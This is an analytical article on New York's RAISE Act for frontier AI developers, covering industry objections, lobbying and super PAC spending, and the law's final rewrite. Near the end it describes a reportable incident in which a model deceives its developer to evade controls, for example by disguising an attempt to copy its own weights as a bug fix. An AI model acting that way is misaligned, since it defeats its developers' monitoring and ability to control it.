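Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called RAISE an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. In May the Chamber had signed a letter that gave the number as more than 2,000. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, thezvi replied that "exactly zero" of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He was right about any startup that hadn't spent more than $100 million training frontier models, because the bill didn't cover those. Based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

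The American Innovators Network tried to answer this point by saying that the $100 million total covered a company's entire life and all the research behind its models, "so every startup will eventually be covered". It was right that the total has no time limit but wrong about the research, because print B counts only final training runs that produce frontier models. A startup could spend $4 million a year on ordinary models for 50 years, and none of that $200 million would count towards the total.

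The network added that more efficient training would bring more companies over the bill's dollar threshold. It should do the opposite, because a company could build the same model for less money while the threshold stayed the same.

Tech:NYC raised a more plausible worry, that the bill would keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest AI. Those industries would have no duties under RAISE if they only used other companies' models, so the harm would be indirect and would depend on whether developers raised prices or withheld products.

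### Open-weight models and the compute threshold

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The AI Alliance argued that developers of these models can't control how people use them after release, so a duty to anticipate misuse would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. The investors feared that individuals and small teams would face the same legal risk, but the spending threshold excludes nearly all such developers.

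For the large developers it did cover, the June text required less control after release than the alliance implied. The cybersecurity duty applies only to models "within the large developer's control", which excludes copies on other people's computers. The harder decision is whether to release a model at all, given what it could do with its safeguards stripped out. The developer could publish a model that, once stripped, gives no more help with a biological weapon than a textbook does. If the stripped model could guide a novice through building the weapon, publishing it would probably break the deployment ban. Offering the same model through the company's own servers might still be lawful, because staff can watch for misuse and cut people off.

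The alliance was right that RAISE would be harder on open models, but "ban" was an exaggeration. A cautious company might still withhold a safe model because the act does not define "unreasonable". The Decoder understated the act's reach when it reported that companies are not liable for models that are later modified. The safety plan has to cover modification, and harm from a modified model can count if it passes the foreseeability test.

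The AI Alliance also called computing power a bad measure of risk, since small, efficient models already competed with the largest ones. This criticism of the threshold is reasonable, but it supports a wider law, because if a cheap model can be dangerous, RAISE's main fault is leaving it out. The gap would also grow, because the act has no procedure for lowering its thresholds as computing gets cheaper. However, a company can estimate its operations and costs before it starts training, while a rule based on dangerous abilities would require tests whose results the company couldn't know in advance.

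### Conflicting rules and models withheld from New York

Hedger warned of a "fractured and potentially contradictory" set of state laws but named no law that RAISE would contradict. Once California passed SB 53, the overlap would have meant more paperwork for developers, but they could have obeyed both laws. For example, a company that met New York's 72-hour deadline would also have met California's 15-day one.

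The May signatories made a related complaint that New York would regulate developers with no business ties to the state. This was fair, because the original print had no territorial limit. Print A added one, but in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState still expected the bill to create a de facto national standard because it covered models "operating" in New York.

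The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists", and Gounardes said Congress seemed unable to legislate. That is a good answer to people who wanted federal rules soon, but not to those who wanted no rules.

The associations' responses to the December deal show how their positions differed. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state laws. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but still objected to a growing patchwork, despite the alignment with California.

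Hedger also objected on constitutional grounds. NetChoice had persuaded a federal appeals court in California that requiring websites to give opinions on their own potential harms compels speech, and Hedger argued that RAISE's safety plans posed the same problem. That court's rulings do not bind courts in New York. Under the June text, striking down one part would leave the rest in force, so even if a New York judge agreed with Hedger, the deployment ban could survive without the duty to publish.

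The AI Alliance predicted in its letter that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them, but it named no provider that planned to do so. A licence with that restriction might not have exempted the developer from the act, because the model would still be operating in New York if someone there downloaded it anyway. A company with a closed model could block New York customers more reliably, but it would also have to avoid developing or using the model there itself.

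Bores gave Andrews another reason to doubt that companies would leave, saying RAISE held them to "even less than what they promised" in their voluntary commitments. Several already published safety plans, so giving up New York's customers to avoid similar work would make little commercial sense. However, a company can abandon a voluntary promise without risking a $10 million fine.

### Unproven benefits and the university exemption

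The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency, Transformer reported. The May signatories had likewise asked for a clear goal and evidence that the benefits would exceed the costs. The June text contains neither a stated goal nor such evidence and goes straight from its title to its definitions, though its purpose is easy to infer from the definition of critical harm.

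The sponsors found it harder to show that the law would work, because nobody can point to a disaster that a new safety rule has already prevented. They relied partly on analogy, with Gounardes asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. California's expert report on frontier AI gave firmer support that June. According to Transformer, it found growing evidence that AI models could contribute to weapons risks. But the report also recommended third-party risk assessment, which New York had just removed from its bill, so it supports the sponsors' view of the danger better than it supports their chosen remedy.

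The American Innovators Network argued that RAISE duplicated safeguards many developers already had. If so, the bill would do less good than its sponsors hoped and cost those developers less than the network claimed elsewhere on the same page.

R Street and its co-signatories also asked why a bill about dangerous models would exempt Empire AI, a state-backed research project involving New York's universities. The bill exempts academic research at colleges and universities without naming Empire AI. The signatories still had a point, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university builds it. They took the exemption as a sign that the whole law was unnecessary, but legislators who accepted their reasoning could just as easily have removed the exemption.

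### The count of letters

The San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of 79 letters to legislators backed the bill, including letters from AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent experts. It did not explain how it counted them.

A tally like this counts letters, and their number depends partly on how well each side organised. A letter from one person counts the same as the investors' letter with 31 signatories or the joint letter with nine. The tally therefore can't show that 92 percent of the industry, or of New Yorkers, supported RAISE. But some startups and some investors did write in favour of the bill.

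## What lobbying records, spending and the final law show

Companies that lobby in New York must report which bills they worked on, but not whether they supported or opposed them. A filing can therefore show that a company paid to influence the RAISE Act, but not what it asked for. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbyists to state a position, according to *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), in which the watchdog group Reinvent Albany argues for changing New York's rule.

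### The companies' filings

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). This is the most direct evidence that either company lobbied on the bill, since neither seems to have commented on it in its own name. Both belonged to associations that opposed RAISE, so they were probably lobbying against it, but the filings would look the same if they had only wanted amendments.

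Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to state ethics commission data reported in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the bill the month before, and Governor Hochul could still negotiate changes to it. Anthropic may have registered to influence those changes or, like much of the industry, to prepare for the 2026 legislative session.

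Freely available reporting on these filings gives no figure for what any of the four companies spent in New York. Spending amounts wouldn't reveal the companies' positions. The San Francisco Public Press found in California's records that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on that state's SB 53, a bill the company ended up endorsing.

### Contracts and advertisements

The trade groups' spending is easier to interpret because they stated their aims in advertisements. The American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to state disclosure records that Transformer reviewed. In one contract, J Strategies promised "hyperlocal activation services", such as recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. The network was also fighting other AI bills, so not all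 of this money was spent on RAISE.

The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that paid for Google ads about RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June. Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 from June to early August and appeared about 2 million times. Some gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The network also advertised on X, which publishes no spending data, so the total is higher.

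The AI Alliance began its own ad campaign on November 23, less than a month before Hochul signed the bill. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) used Meta's public archive of ads on its platforms to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000. The ads warned that RAISE would "stifle job growth" and may have reached more than two million people.

Meta belongs to the alliance, as do New York University, Cornell and several other universities. Field asked nine academic members whether they knew they were part of an advertising campaign against the bill. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment in time for publication. Membership alone doesn't show that Meta or any of the universities approved the ads.

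### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Much larger sums went to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz's two founders have given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to federal election records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*.

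Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress, and Leading the Future made him its top target. In December, while Hochul was deciding on RAISE and the primary was still more than six months away, the group released an ad saying his bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Lapowsky suggested in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the group may also have been trying to influence Hochul.

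Brockman's donation shows what he was willing to fund, which may differ from what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

OpenAI may not be fully separate from the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities funded him and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates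 had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Federal records list the super PAC's donors, but Build American AI doesn't have to name its own, so outsiders can't check Leamer's claim about its funding.

Even if Leamer was right, Leading the Future's ads are weak evidence of OpenAI's view of RAISE. OpenAI welcomed the law in December 2025, the same month that the super PAC was attacking Bores for sponsoring it. Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026, after spending millions of dollars against Bores.

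Meta put $65 million of company money into other super PACs, and Anthropic put in $20 million, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Because these were corporate decisions, they are better evidence of company policy than Brockman's gift. But Meta's money was mostly for candidates in California, so it is weak evidence of its position on RAISE.

### How Bores's race ended

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assemblymember. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

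Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing Bores. Super PACs that favour AI regulation, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, had spent $19 million supporting him. Rogelberg's headline attributes all $27 million to Anthropic and OpenAI, but several groups contributed to the $19 million, and no public record shows that OpenAI contributed to the $8 million.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its opponents outspent it by more than two to one, so its money doesn't obviously explain the outcome. Lasher was the favourite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either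 of you", so his victory is hard to read as a vote against RAISE.

Anthropic's support for a group that backed Bores is consistent with its praise for the signed law, but doesn't show that the company wanted the bill's June text a year earlier.

### Hochul's rewrite

In early December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the whole June text with California's SB 53, almost word for word, two people who had seen her edits told Lapowsky. The proposal capped fines at $1 million and dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models. It also went further than Tech:NYC, the city's industry group, had asked. The same people said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's.

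The sponsors won some changes, although one source described Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it". City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents after Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. They also won a new oversight office and a requirement that safety plans describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk.

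Hochul signed the bill on December 19. In her approval message, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a similar complaint in June, but her lawyers could easily have noticed the undefined terms themselves.

Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S.8828, on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text passed in June was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it was apparently in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it.

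The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration for developers on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### How the objections fared

S.8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), addressed some of the industry's objections but not others.

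| Objection | Who raised it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations | Clark | Maximums fall from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, still by severity |
| Risk to smaller companies and startups | Clark, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network | Main duties and the attorney general's penalties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
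| "Safety incident" too broad | Clark | A narrower list, with most events requiring death or injury |
| 72 hours too short | Clark | 72 hours stays |
| No clear chance to correct a deficient plan | Clark | Still no right to cure |
| De facto ban on large open models | AI Alliance | No deployment ban; plans must cover security only for unreleased weights |
| Computing power a poor measure of risk | AI Alliance | The threshold of 10^26 operations stays; the dollar thresholds for computing go |
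| Conflicting state laws | NetChoice | Mostly California's wording, plus New York's own registration, fees and rules |
| Safety plans compel speech | NetChoice | Plans stay, and developers must also publish a report on each new model |
| No stated goal | R Street and its co-signatories | A new opening section sets out findings and intent |
| Exemption for Empire AI | R Street and its co-signatories | Exemption stays and now names Empire AI |

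The law comes closest to a right to cure, or a chance to fix a violation before being penalized, in its registration rules. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts with the new office, which must give notice and hold a hearing before it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. The law doesn't require a similar warning for a company that publishes a deficient safety plan.

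The revenue test helps startups that have spent heavily on training but have little revenue. As in California, these startups have only the lighter reporting duties, and the attorney general's penalties don't apply to them.

But dropping the dollar thresholds also brings in developers that the June text left out. For example, a company with two very large training runs at $95 million each is now a frontier developer, and if its revenue is above $500 million, all of the act's duties apply to it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will become frontier developers.

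Companies that distil other developers' models gained the most, because the final law omits the June text's separate rule for distilled models. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly trained models by distillation.

### What a company must report within 72 hours

Under the final law, the 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer determines that one has occurred, instead of when it learns of one. The law keeps the June text's reasonable-belief test as an alternative. Without that test, a company could delay its report by putting off the determination.

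The final law made a bigger change to what counts as an incident. The June text required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft pointed to a higher risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the 72-hour reporting period might not start until months after the theft. Billy Richling, Gounardes's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the original clause on stolen weights "to close a loophole".

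The final law also covers loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind of incident, which does not require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

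A company may well have to report a model's blocked attempt to copy its own weights, therefore, if the model disguised the copying as part of a bug fix, but probably doesn't have to if the model made no attempt to hide it.

### Prevention lost, or a law stronger than California's

The San Francisco Public Press compared the final law with the June text and concluded that the rewrite "eliminated the law's preventive power". Gounardes was comparing the law with those of other states when he told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country".

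The newspaper is right about the most important provisions lost, the deployment ban and early warning of stolen weights. But it goes too far in saying that companies would report only after an incident had led to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, because the clause on deceptive models applies even if no harm has occurred.

The final law also retains some power to prevent dangerous releases through the safety plan. A large developer must follow its own plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. If the plan rules out releasing a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, releasing one would break the law. But the company writes the plan and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new plan and its reasons, so it could weaken the plan, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards.

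Gounardes has a good case on several points. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, its maximum fine for repeat violations is three times as high, and large developers must register and help pay for the office that oversees them. That office can also write rules and add reporting or publication requirements, while California gave its agency no comparable power. In September, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch is neither a report nor a publication, so requiring one would probably take a new law.

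New York's final law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it still does not protect whistleblowers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

### Whether the money changed the bill

There is some evidence that lobbying affected the outcome. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that tech and AI lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations had "no impact on government decisions".

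Industry groups spent money from June and Hochul weakened the bill in December, but this timing doesn't prove that the spending influenced her. She could have made the same changes for other reasons. California had passed a law in September whose text she could reuse. On December 11, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, and Hochul may have thought a law like California's would be easier to defend.

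She was also raising money for her 2026 re-election campaign from people on both sides. Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. It isn't clear why one side's donations would have influenced her decision more than the other's.

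The final terms don't closely match the industry's requests either. The law did not address Clark's complaints about the deadline and the right to cure, and it added registration fees and rulemaking powers that the bill's opponents had not asked for. Much of the $8 million spent against Bores probably came after the signing, too late to affect the law.

Companies could also have shaped New York's law without spending anything there. California's legislature had already weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, and Hochul copied the result. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a last-minute amendment in California added the rule that a theft of model weights counts only if it hurts someone. Whoever won that change also got it in New York, where lobbying records would not show it.

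No public document appears to link Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta to a particular edit in the final law. Drafts marked up by each company would be much better evidence, but New York doesn't publish records of the negotiations behind a chapter amendment.
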